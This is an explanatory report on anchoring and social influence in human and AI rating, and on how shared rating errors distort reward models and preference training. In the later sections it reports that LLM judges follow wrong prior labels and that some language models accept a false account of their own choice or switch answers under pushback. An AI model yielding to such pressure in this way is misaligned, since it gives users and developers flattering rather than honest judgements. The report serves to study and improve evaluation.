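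One-point changes were enough to alter which proposals won. If the organisers had used the revised scores instead of the original ones, only two of the six winners would have kept their place. This is something of a worst case, because the invented reviewers all disagreed with the score every time, whereas real colleagues would sometimes have confirmed it. The reviewers were anonymous to each other, which makes informational influence the likelier explanation.

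Among the reviewers, women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and the most highly cited reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than others. Reviewers who keep their scores gain influence over the final average, and there was little sign that they deserved it. Men's and women's original scores were about equally close to the other reviewers' average, and a reviewer's citation record was almost unrelated to that closeness. Teplitskiy told Times Higher Education, in *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from ‘peers’*, that taking other experts' opinions into account is generally good, but that he was concerned that some groups revised more than others.

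The experiments disagree on whether people follow praise or criticism more readily. On the news site, only upvotes had a lasting effect. Among the medical reviewers, those who had given very high scores lowered them 64% of the time, while those who had given very low scores raised them only 24% of the time. That comparison wasn't randomised, because a reviewer at the top of the scale could only see lower scores. When reviewers had given middle scores, chance decided whether they saw higher or lower ones, and they responded to both about equally often. A developer therefore can't assume that the bias always pushes scores in the same direction.

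### Better individuals, worse groups

The experiments with planted ratings show that people follow worthless information. Real earlier ratings usually contain some truth, so these experiments don't settle whether following them does harm. That question has caused much argument, partly because the answer can differ between individuals and the group.

Lorenz and colleagues put their students into groups of twelve and had them answer each question five times in a row. One question was how many murders the police registered in Switzerland in 2006. Between rounds, the students saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates. Both kinds of feedback made the estimates more similar without significantly reducing the group's error.

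Simon Farrell objected that individual students had in fact improved, and earned more money as a result. In *Reply to Farrell* (2011), Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues explain why both findings can be true. They use an identity called the diversity prediction theorem:

error of the average = average individual error − diversity

All three terms use squared distances. The error of the average is the squared distance between the group's average and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between the estimates and the group's average. If diversity falls and the group's average stays the same, the average individual error must fall by the same amount.

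Suppose an answer deserves 4 out of 7, and three raters give it 3, 5 and 7. Their average is 5, so the group's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 1, 1 and 9, which average 3.67, and the diversity (the variance of the ratings) is 2.67. The raters then see the average and each moves halfway towards it, to 4, 5 and 6. The average individual squared error drops to 1.67, so the raters are much more accurate as individuals. But their average is still 5, so the group's squared error is still 1. The correct score has also moved from inside the range of ratings to its edge. Someone who saw the closer scores would have more confidence in the average, even though it is no more accurate.

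This kind of convergence gives no benefit to a developer who keeps only the average, and it reduces the spread, which was a useful warning that the raters were unsure. If some people move further than others, the average changes and can become more or less accurate. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012) models the experiment mathematically and concludes that the result depends on where the group starts. A few huge guesses inflated the average that the students saw, which pulled the typical estimate upwards. This helps a group that starts well below the truth and harms one that starts above it.

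Choosing between two options resembles a preference comparison more than estimating a number does. Frey and van de Rijt (2021) studied such choices in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, using questions such as which of two shapes is larger or which of two paintings is by Van Gogh. People answered in sequence, and some could see how many earlier participants had chosen each option. The main analysis covered questions that most people got right on their own. Eight laboratory sessions produced 200 majority verdicts under each condition (figures from the paper's appendix). The majority was right in 179 cases when people answered blind and in 160 when they could see the count, so the share of wrong majorities roughly doubled, from 10.5% to 20%. Blind voting did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other.

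Individual answers were nevertheless more accurate when people could see the count, as the cascade model predicts. Yang and Grenier (2025), in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, illustrate this with three groups of three people. When people answer blind, each group has two right answers and one wrong one, so six of nine individuals and all three majorities are right. When votes are visible, two groups become unanimously right. In the third, the person with the wrong answer speaks first and wins over one of the others. The two correct votes gained are in groups whose majorities were already right, while the one lost makes the third group's majority wrong. Seven of nine individuals are now right, but only two of three majorities are.

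Adding more raters doesn't necessarily correct early mistakes. In an online experiment with groups of up to 100, Frey and van de Rijt found that groups eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities on difficult questions showed no tendency to correct themselves. The second fifty people in a group, who saw larger counts, also followed the visible majority more closely than the first fifty.

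The evidence conflicts on whether paying people for their own accuracy makes them think for themselves, so it makes no clear case for relying on pay to keep raters independent. *Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) describes an experiment in which people who earned money for individual accuracy moved towards the group's average, and the group became less accurate. When the reward depended on the group's performance, diversity and group accuracy increased. In Frey and van de Rijt's online groups, however, participants with purely individual rewards followed the count about a third less than those whose pay also depended on the group.

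### When seeing other votes helps

Seeing other people's votes doesn't always harm a group. *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, which draws on more than 500,000 responses from nearly 2,000 people, reports that social influence led to herding and worse group performance in some instances. *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* uses computer simulations to argue that influence can improve voting decisions. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the order of events.

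In Frey and van de Rijt's experiments, people saw earlier votes before casting their own. In other experiments, everyone votes alone first, then sees the others' independent votes and can revise. This can make the group more accurate. Yang and Grenier describe a 2022 experiment of this kind by Becker and colleagues, in which seeing the other answers improved groups that started above 50% accuracy and harmed those that started below it.

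Yang and Grenier try to explain both results with one formula. Applied to a wrong answer, it gives the chance that the next person picks it:

P(picks the wrong answer) = (1 − w) · q + w · S(y)

Here q is the chance of choosing the wrong answer when alone, y is the share of visible votes that answer already has, and w is the weight people give to those votes, like the weight of an anchor. S(y) slightly exaggerates the visible majority, since people tend to follow a majority more than in proportion to its size. Yang and Grenier use S(y) = y² / (y² + (1 − y)²), so an answer with 75% of the votes has a pull of 90%.

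Suppose a wrong answer has 75% of the votes, and people answering alone would choose it 30% of the time. If w is 0.5, the next person picks it with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.60. That is below 75%, so its share shrinks until it reaches about 17%. If w is 0.75, the probability is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.75, which equals the answer's current share, so the error persists. On an easier question, where only 10% would choose the wrong answer alone, the probability at the same w is 0.70 and the group recovers. This matches the contrast between easy and difficult questions in the online experiment.

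Many groups seem to stay below the point of lock-in. Yang and Grenier cite a 2022 analysis by van de Rijt, which found that people picked an inferior option less often than its popularity would suggest. The settings ranged from Asch's line-judgment experiments to crowdfunding and product reviews.

Voting in sequence is riskier than voting blind and then revising together, because a few wrong votes at the start can sway the rest. A group that votes blind first goes wrong only if many of its members are wrong at once. In simulations with moderate influence and fairly easy questions, Yang and Grenier found that sequential voting lowered the majority's accuracy and revising together raised it. They set the strength of influence separately for different experiments, so their results show that one mechanism could account for all the findings but don't rule out other mechanisms.

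The advantage of blind voting also depends on people being right more often than wrong. If most people would choose the wrong answer on their own, a large blind majority is almost certain to choose it too. When Frey and van de Rijt looked at such questions separately, the blind majority in groups of 100 was right only 9% of the time, compared with 30% when people could see the vote count. This was presumably because a few lucky early votes could lead the rest to the right answer. The laboratory groups tended to show the same pattern, but online groups of 15 did not benefit from seeing the count. These figures are rough because the experiments included few questions of this kind.

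Fluent falsehoods in AI answers can cause the same problem, but showing raters each other's votes would be a poor solution because even at 30%, the majority is usually wrong. A developer would do better to find raters who can check the claim.

### When a second rater sees the first rater's label

Some labelling pipelines send each item to a second person, who sees the first person's label and either confirms or changes it. This is a two-person version of sequential voting, but the second rater may feel more pressure to agree, because changing a label usually takes more effort than accepting it.

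Such a review may not improve accuracy. Suppose both raters are right 70% of the time, and the second keeps the first label in half the cases where they privately disagree with it. Both are right in 49% of cases, so the final label is right in all of those. They disagree in 42% of cases, and because each is equally likely to be right, the final label is right in half of those, which adds 21%. The total is 70%, the same as for one rater alone, and it would still be 70% if the second rater always deferred or never did.

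The review does raise the apparent agreement between the raters. Two blind raters would agree on 58% of items, but here the second rater confirms 79% of the labels. Half of the disagreements, the items that most needed another look, therefore go unrecorded. If a third blind rater settled every disagreement between two blind raters, accuracy would rise to 78.4%, the same as a majority vote of three. If the third rater saw only the items on which the reviewer changed the label, accuracy would reach only 74%.

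The calculation applies to reviewers who are no better than the first rater and who defer regardless of who is more likely to be right. A real review can do better. The reviewer may be more skilled, or may defer mainly when unsure, in which case the first label adds useful information. Seeing the label can also help the reviewer notice something they would have missed, such as a false date.

The most direct evidence comes from Eickhoff's *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (2018), in which crowd workers judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic. Working alone, they matched expert labels about 80% of the time. In one version of the task, Eickhoff showed them invented counts of how many out of ten earlier workers had called the document relevant. Higher counts made them more likely to call it relevant, whether or not it was, though counts between four and six made little difference.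 When Eickhoff showed workers the true earlier votes instead, accuracy fell to 76%, and later workers seemed to be copying early mistakes.

In a larger test with 4,500 topic-document pairs and three workers per pair, accuracy was 79% with a neutral design and 69% when workers could see the earlier votes. The drop ranged from one percentage point on some medical topics to 22 points on one set of news topics.

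These results are worse than the cascade model predicts, and they conflict with the finding that visible votes make individuals more accurate. Copying can explain why workers make the same mistakes, but it shouldn't lower their average accuracy, because an earlier vote is on average as accurate as the judgement it replaces. Perhaps some workers read less carefully once they could see the count of earlier votes. They earned three cents per label, so they had a reason to take shortcuts. If that's the explanation, accuracy may fall less among well-paid raters who have time to read.

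The errors also carried over into programs trained on the labels. Eickhoff trained two kinds of search-ranking program and tested each on three document collections. In five of the six comparisons, the program trained on visible-vote labels ranked documents significantly worse than the one trained on neutral-design labels. With the visible-vote labels, one of the two kinds also did worse on all three collections than a standard ranking formula that needs no training. These programs learned from relevance labels, not preference comparisons, but a reward model also can't identify which raters copied.

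A dataset's users can't easily tell whether this has happened. According to *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, such biases go unnoticed in practice unless someone specifically tests or controls for them. A developer can test sequential review fairly easily by hiding the first label from the second rater on a random sample of items and comparing the agreement rate on those items with the rate on the rest. If raters agree on 79% of items when the label is visible and 58% when it isn't, the extra 21 points come from seeing the label.

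If a pipeline needs a review step, the second rater can record a judgement before seeing the first rater's label, then decide whether to revise that judgement. The developer should keep both versions. The original judgement can be used in a blind vote, and comparing the two versions shows how often the second rater deferred to the first rater.

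## What happens when raters see a machine's suggestion first

In some labelling pipelines, a language model proposes a label for each item and people confirm or correct it. This resembles a second rater checking a first rater's label, except that one model can supply the first label for every item and every rater, so its mistakes can affect all the labels. Several experiments show that people follow such suggestions, and that wrong ones cause errors people wouldn't have made alone. None of the experiments asked people which AI answer they preferred, though one asked them to check whether an AI's answers were correct.

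Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, borrow an explanation from survey research, where one person often checks another's coding of people's answers. Checkers try to save mental effort by relying on shortcuts such as first impressions. They accept more from a source they like or consider competent. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so even its mistakes seem to have a reason. All of this applies strongly to a language model that writes fluently and is usually right. Accepting its label also takes one click, while correcting it may mean working out the right one.

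Beck and colleagues also cite a 2010 study of grammatical labelling, which found that people made more systematic errors when they corrected a program's labels and more random ones when they worked unaided.

### How suggestions change the crowd's answer

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how closely people follow a model's suggestions, using more than 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, workers read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines, and chose which of 20 themes, such as mistrust or getting back to normal, applied to each. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked unaided. The others saw the themes that GPT-4 had picked, shown as a line of text, as a line of text that mentioned AI, or as options already highlighted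 on the screen.

The majority of workers chose 40% of GPT-4's themes without suggestions and 81–87% with them, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. The share of GPT-4's themes that all five workers chose rose from 8% to 38% when the options were already highlighted.

The suggestions didn't save time. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, partly because those who saw suggestions also answered a question about how helpful they were. Workers who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better, but they failed comprehension checks about as often as workers who saw none.

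Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to grade GPT-4, as a developer might. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the majority labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Each model's own labels were identical in both tests, so the scores rose only because the reference labels had changed.

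Suppose, for example, that a model assigns a theme to ten excerpts. Unaided workers assign it to eight, including four of the model's ten. Precision is 4/10, recall is 4/8, and F1 is 0.44. If the workers instead see the model's ten suggestions first, accept eight and add two excerpts of their own, precision and recall are both 8/10, and F1 rises to 0.80. The test is now circular because the developer is grading the model partly against its own answers.

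The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to contain. Unaided workers found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19.

Schroeder and colleagues note that they deliberately chose an ambiguous task and that crowd workers may be especially easy to influence. Experts might be harder to influence.

### Does following the suggestion improve the label?

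The workers may have been right to follow GPT-4. There is no objective answer to which themes a conversation contains, so the experiment can't show whether their labels got better or worse.

Suggestions can help people who know little about a subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by copying its answer every time.

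But a suggestion that makes each rater more accurate can still make their majority vote less accurate. Suppose raters are right 70% of the time on their own and the model is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each rater copies the model's suggestion half the time and otherwise uses their own judgement.

| Raters per item | Majority right without suggestions | Majority right with suggestions |
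|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 75% |
| 3 | 78% | 81% |
| 5 | 84% | 83% |
| 101 | Over 99.99% | 80% |

With 101 raters, the majority is only as accurate as the model. When the suggestion is wrong, each rater has a 35% chance of choosing the right answer, so the majority of a large group almost always repeats the mistake. In this example, the suggestions would help a developer who collects one label per item. However, a reward model trained on those labels could learn any mistake the suggesting model makes regularly.

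Suggestions also make the labels a worse test of the model. In the same example, a majority of five unaided raters would agree with the model 70% of the time, which understates its accuracy of 80% because the raters make mistakes too. A majority of five raters who had seen the suggestions would agree with it 93% of the time. Adding more raters brings the unaided figure closer to 80% and the figure with suggestions closer to 100%.

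To tell when a machine's suggestions help raters and when they anchor them, a study needs correct answers from an independent source and some suggestions that the researchers know are wrong. It also needs a group of raters who see no suggestions, to show which mistakes people would have made anyway.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked 243 people to diagnose a made-up disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from a pretend AI that kept making the same kind of mistake. On the pictures the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made errors about a third of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone, so most of their errors came from following the AI.

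Part of the bias remained when people later classified more pictures without the AI. Warning people that AI can make mistakes helped somewhat, but those who were warned still made more errors than those who worked alone. In another of Vicente and Matute's experiments, telling people how often the AI was wrong protected them better than telling them how often it was right. The task was simple and visual, so the size of these effects may not carry over to rating AI answers.

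### Who corrects the machine?

In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 crowd workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly read from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves and had expert answers for every table. They measured accuracy on the last seven of ten tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong. The workers were right about two-thirds of the time, compared with 43% for someone who accepted every suggestion.

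Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. If the same is true of AI answers, human checkers will find slips but miss many mistakes that take expertise to notice.

Half the workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others and missed more errors, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared after adjusting for the workers' characteristics.

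Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start didn't make workers noticeably more careful later, and a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the roughly 1,230 workers who had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, the more sceptical ones caught more errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. Workers who liked AI missed more errors. Workers aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger ones.

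Most of the suggestions in this experiment were wrong, which favoured sceptics, so they may not do better when errors are rarer. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 20% of correct suggestions, while an enthusiast catches 60% and wrongly rejects 10%. The sceptic is right 80% of the time, however many suggestions are wrong. The enthusiast is right 73% of the time if four in seven suggestions are wrong, and 89% of the time if only 5% are.

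Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so their experiment can't show whether the suggestions helped or harmed overall.

### Checking an AI's answer with research

Raters might do better if they had time to check a suggestion properly. Whether they would is a central question in scalable oversight, the search for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

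In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on the same kinds of subject as before. For each question, participants gave their own estimate, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

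The list didn't help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups became more confident in its answer after their research. One participant who found nothing that disputed the wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because both groups saw GPT-4's answer before they did any research. Questions that mislead GPT-4 may also mislead people who have never seen its answer. Ten other people researched the questions without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, but ten people are too few to support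 firm conclusions.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the same work, states that these null results apply only to the simple methods and settings tested and provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Every question had only two possible answers. On the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggested research questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Expert raters, or people checking easier answers, might show less bias.

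The earlier experiment with GPT-3.5 was more encouraging. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a method similar to using an AI devil's advocate. These participants were more accurate than the others on questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Judging first and seeing the suggestion later

Asking raters to judge an item before they see a suggestion protects that first judgement, but they may still abandon it afterwards. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues compared judging before and after seeing a suggestion in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). People read testimony about criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A simulated AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low and was wrong in a third of the cases. One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed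 or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first.

In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases as high, medium or low probability. A judgement counted as right if it matched the testimony.

| Share of people who were right | Saw the AI first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, case where the AI was wrong | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| Own judgement, both cases where the AI was right | 63.2% | 35.1% |
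| Decision with the wrong AI rating on screen | 34.2% | 43.2% |

People who judged first did much better on the case where the AI was wrong, but most of their advantage disappeared once they saw its rating. The remaining gap was not statistically significant.

Only 25 of the experiment's 150 participants adopted the AI's wrong rating. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on testing language models, therefore overstates the result when it cites the experiment as evidence that people blindly agree with a machine. Another 67 participants chose "medium", so most of those who went wrong were hedging, which was fairly reasonable because the AI had been right in both earlier cases. But their final answers no longer showed what they had thought before seeing the AI's rating.

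In the second experiment, 260 participants judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong, seeing its rating first moved the average judgement from 18 to 28 for defendants who seemed innocent and from 80 to 71 for those who seemed guilty. When the AI was right, the order made no significant difference. Agudo and colleagues take this as a sign that correct support helps less than it may seem to, while incorrect support does real harm.

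The anchoring model offers a simpler explanation. If the AI's "high" counts as 100 and its "low" as 0, the shifts in the cases it got wrong give a weight w of about 0.12. At that weight, correct ratings should move the averages from 19 to about 17 and from 78 to about 80, and the actual averages were 17 and 81. The AI's rating may have had the same weight whether it was right or wrong. It changed little when it was right because people's own ratings were already close to it.

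Other evidence is more favourable to judging first. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. People were most accurate when they made their own prediction, saw an algorithm's estimate and then answered again. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, judging first made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice about food, though they still sometimes followed it.

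It is therefore unclear whether judging first improves the final answer. It is safer to keep the rater's first judgement and treat the AI's suggestion as a separate answer. Suppose again that raters are right 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent. A rater and the model would disagree on 38% of items. If a second rater, who had seen neither answer, settled those disagreements, the final label would be right about 83% of the time. That is as accurate as using five raters who all see the suggestion first, and it takes an average of only 1.38 human ratings per item. Real errors are probably not independent, which would reduce the gain. The developer also couldn't use these labels to grade the same model, because they depend partly on its answers.

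Judging without help has problems too. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that raters find it hard to sum up a long answer in one score and that they refine their criteria as they go. It recommends that experts list the information a good answer should contain and that a program then search the answers for it. The experts would still decide what matters, and they wouldn't start from a machine's score.

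### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

Earlier ratings influence AI judges as well as people. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose that score at random from values below 4, so it contained no information about quality.

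Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included these details. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, and the share of texts it rated 4 or higher fell by 14 percentage points. All these models are older than today's leading ones, so the size of the effect may have changed.

The previous score may not be the only cause, because other details were also added to the prompt. On one text, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 when the prompt said only that the text was a revision, and to 4.36 when it included all the details. Whether the previous score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. This doesn't fit the anchoring model, in which a lower previous score should pull the new one down further. On another text, though, a lower previous score led to a lower rating.

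Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on business messages that people had already labelled as acceptable or not. An older program had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 21.6% of these correctly when it didn't see the program's label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included that wrong label. The researchers then attached wrong labels to messages that the program had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly on its own, but switched to the wrong label on 17 of them.

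Telling the model to ignore the earlier information prevented the loss of accuracy on these messages but didn't reduce the drop in scores when the researchers tried it on a text. Asking the model to reason step by step made that drop larger. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that AI judges' scores can shift with the score attached to a reference answer, much as the human ratings of chatbots did.

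AI judges have one advantage over people, who can't forget a suggestion once they've seen it. A developer can delete earlier scores from the prompt before each rating. This prevents one rating from influencing the next, but it doesn't remove mistakes the models share, such as those Kohli found among judges that never saw each other's votes.

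## What shared rating errors do to a reward model

A reward model learns from all the labels it receives, including those swayed by a neighbouring answer, a vote count or a machine's suggestion. Random errors weaken what the model learns, and errors that all favour the same kind of answer can teach it the wrong preference. Researchers have tested both kinds of error on preference data for AI, but they mostly created the errors themselves, and none of these experiments traces anchoring from a real labelling pipeline to a trained model.

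### Random flips and a shared push

Suppose 60% of raters would prefer answer A to answer B if nothing influenced them. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a lead for A of 0.41 in log-odds. Now suppose that a fraction ε of the labels flips at random, because raters click the wrong button or lose concentration. The chance that a label favours A becomes

observed chance = ε + (1 − 2ε) · true chance

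If 20% of labels flip, the chance falls from 60% to 56% and A's lead shrinks to 0.24. A still scores higher, as it would for any flip rate below 50%.

An influence shared by all raters can reverse which of two responses a reward model scores higher. Suppose raters have a 60% chance of choosing response A over response B. If every rater sees a suggested label for B, and this lowers the chance to 45%, A's log-odds fall from +0.41 to −0.20. A reward model that fits these labels will score B higher.

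| | Chance that one label favours A | A's lead (log-odds) | Majority of 101 favours A | Majority of 1,001 favours A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 60% | +0.41 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% random flips | 56% | +0.24 | 89% | Over 99.9% |
| Shared push towards B | 45% | −0.20 | 16% | 0.1% |

Adding raters makes the right order more certain when the errors are random flips, but it makes the wrong order more certain under the shared push. A reward model that ranks B first would also score higher in a test on labels from the same process, because it would match 55% of them, compared with 45% for a model that correctly ranks A first.

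The influence can change the result without reaching every rater. If half the raters see the suggestion and it lowers their chance of choosing A to 30%, the overall figure falls to 45%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this kind of calculation to argue that stressful working conditions could bias preference data. In their model, the size of the shift depends on how many labels the influence affects and how strongly. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to test it, and its numbers are illustrative.

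Training can work despite a lot of random error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a related method in which programs, rather than human raters, check a model's answers. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without errors. But another model collapsed at 30%, so no single error rate is safe for every model.

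Some shared errors are harmless. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models trained on graded preferences stayed stable under systematic shifts in the labels but got worse as random errors increased. This may be because a shift in how raters use a scale can leave the order of the answers intact. Shared errors do damage when they favour one answer over the other.

### Choice blindness

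A wrong label would matter less if raters noticed and corrected it. Wu tested whether they would by adapting a psychology experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some choices, a page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected. Participants missed 182 of the 200 swaps (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

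In one case, a participant chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

But only 21% of the justifications referred to something in the swapped answer. 34.5% matched the answer the person had originally chosen, and 35.5% were too vague to match either. Many participants therefore seem to have remembered their reasons without noticing that the text had changed. Language models did most of the sorting, though Wu checked it by hand.

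The swap also came after the click, so it couldn't have affected the choice. The experiment shows that asking raters to explain a recorded label is a weak check on whether the label is correct. It doesn't show how often raters choose the wrong answer, or that a suggestion would have changed their minds. The page hid the other answer, and a swap might be easier to spot in the many real labelling tools that keep both on screen.

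Wu then tried a similar trick on 15 language models. Each model chose an answer and explained why, and the next message thanked it for choosing the other one. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the conversation included the model's choice but not its explanation, four of the 15 models accepted the mistake significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

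Open disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the model's choice but urged it to reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time. These models are older than today's leading ones, which may switch at different rates.

### Flipping labels on purpose

In a third experiment, Wu deliberately swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the comparisons used to train reward models. The comparisons came from Anthropic's public set of about 160,000. Wu trained two kinds of reward model, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion.

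The main measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers in a separate test set. Flipping 16.3% of the labels halved the smaller model's margin, and flipping 32.6% halved the larger model's. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that a model ranked correctly, fell much more slowly, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%.

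Wu's warning that developers who watch only accuracy will miss the corruption is fair, but the pattern is roughly what the formula for random flips predicts. Flipping 25% of labels, a rate between Wu's two figures, should halve a small lead. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random flips don't reverse that order on average. They do make the estimates less precise, which is probably why accuracy declined at all.

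Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed both models' ability to tell good answers from bad ones, while flipping the clearest pairs left it largely intact. Compared with training on clean data, the smaller model reversed 40% of its rankings after the small-margin pairs were flipped and 23% after the clearest pairs were flipped.

If this result holds up, it matters for anchoring, because outside influences probably change close calls most often. But it is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry formula. Flipping every label changes the share of people who prefer A from 55% to 45% on a close call, but from 90% to 10% on a clear one. Wu suggests that close calls contribute more to what a reward model learns, which is true when the labels are correct. But a reversed label draws a larger penalty on a clear pair than on a close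 call, so it should pull the model harder in the wrong direction. Someone should repeat the experiment before developers rely on it.

Finally, Wu used best-of-N selection to test what the corrupted reward models would do in use. A language model writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With N = 1, the reward model has no influence. A larger N gives it more answers to choose from, so if it favours a bad feature, that feature is more likely to appear in the selected answer.

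Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used reward models to select the best answer to each, and scored the selected answers with a reward model trained on clean labels. When the selecting model was also trained on clean labels, the selected answers scored 0.335 points higher than answers picked at random. This gain shrank as the share of flipped labels in the selecting model's training data grew, and it disappeared at 50%.

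Even the model trained on 50% flipped labels gave the responses it picked higher scores as N increased. Wu calls this an illusion of improvement. It would happen with any scoring method, because the highest of 64 scores is nearly always above the highest of two, even if the scores are random. The result is still a good reason not to judge progress by the reward model's own scores.

These results are an imperfect guide to practice. The judge was another of Wu's reward models, so the best-of-N test doesn't show what people would have preferred. Production reward models are usually much larger, and Wu didn't run the full reinforcement learning stage. Above all, none of the flips pushed the labels towards a particular kind of answer, as an anchor or a popular first vote might.

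### When the errors point the same way

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested such a push directly. They signed each answer in a public dataset with a first name that suggests a gender and an ethnicity. Sixty simulated raters then compared the answers, and most of them leaned towards the same signatures. A typical rater would have picked an answer signed with a woman's name over an equally good one signed with a man's about 73% of the time.

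They trained language models on these comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the language model without first training a separate reward model. The smaller model signed with a woman's name half the time before this training and 96% of the time afterwards. The bias towards women's names was therefore much stronger in the finished model than in the ratings.

Individual raters' quirks had no such effect, because a language model has no information about who rated an answer. It can't learn to favour women's names for one rater and men's names for another, and can learn only the preferences that raters share.

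Ferrara and colleagues found something similar with 227 real raters, who tended to prefer longer answers. DPO lengthened the smaller model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). Some of that increase may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes better.

The bias grows because reinforcement learning rewards even a small advantage every time it appears. In the standard formula, adding Δr to the reward gap between two answers multiplies the odds that the model writes the favoured one by exp(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a shared influence raises preference for an answer from 50% to 53%, so Δr is 0.12. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

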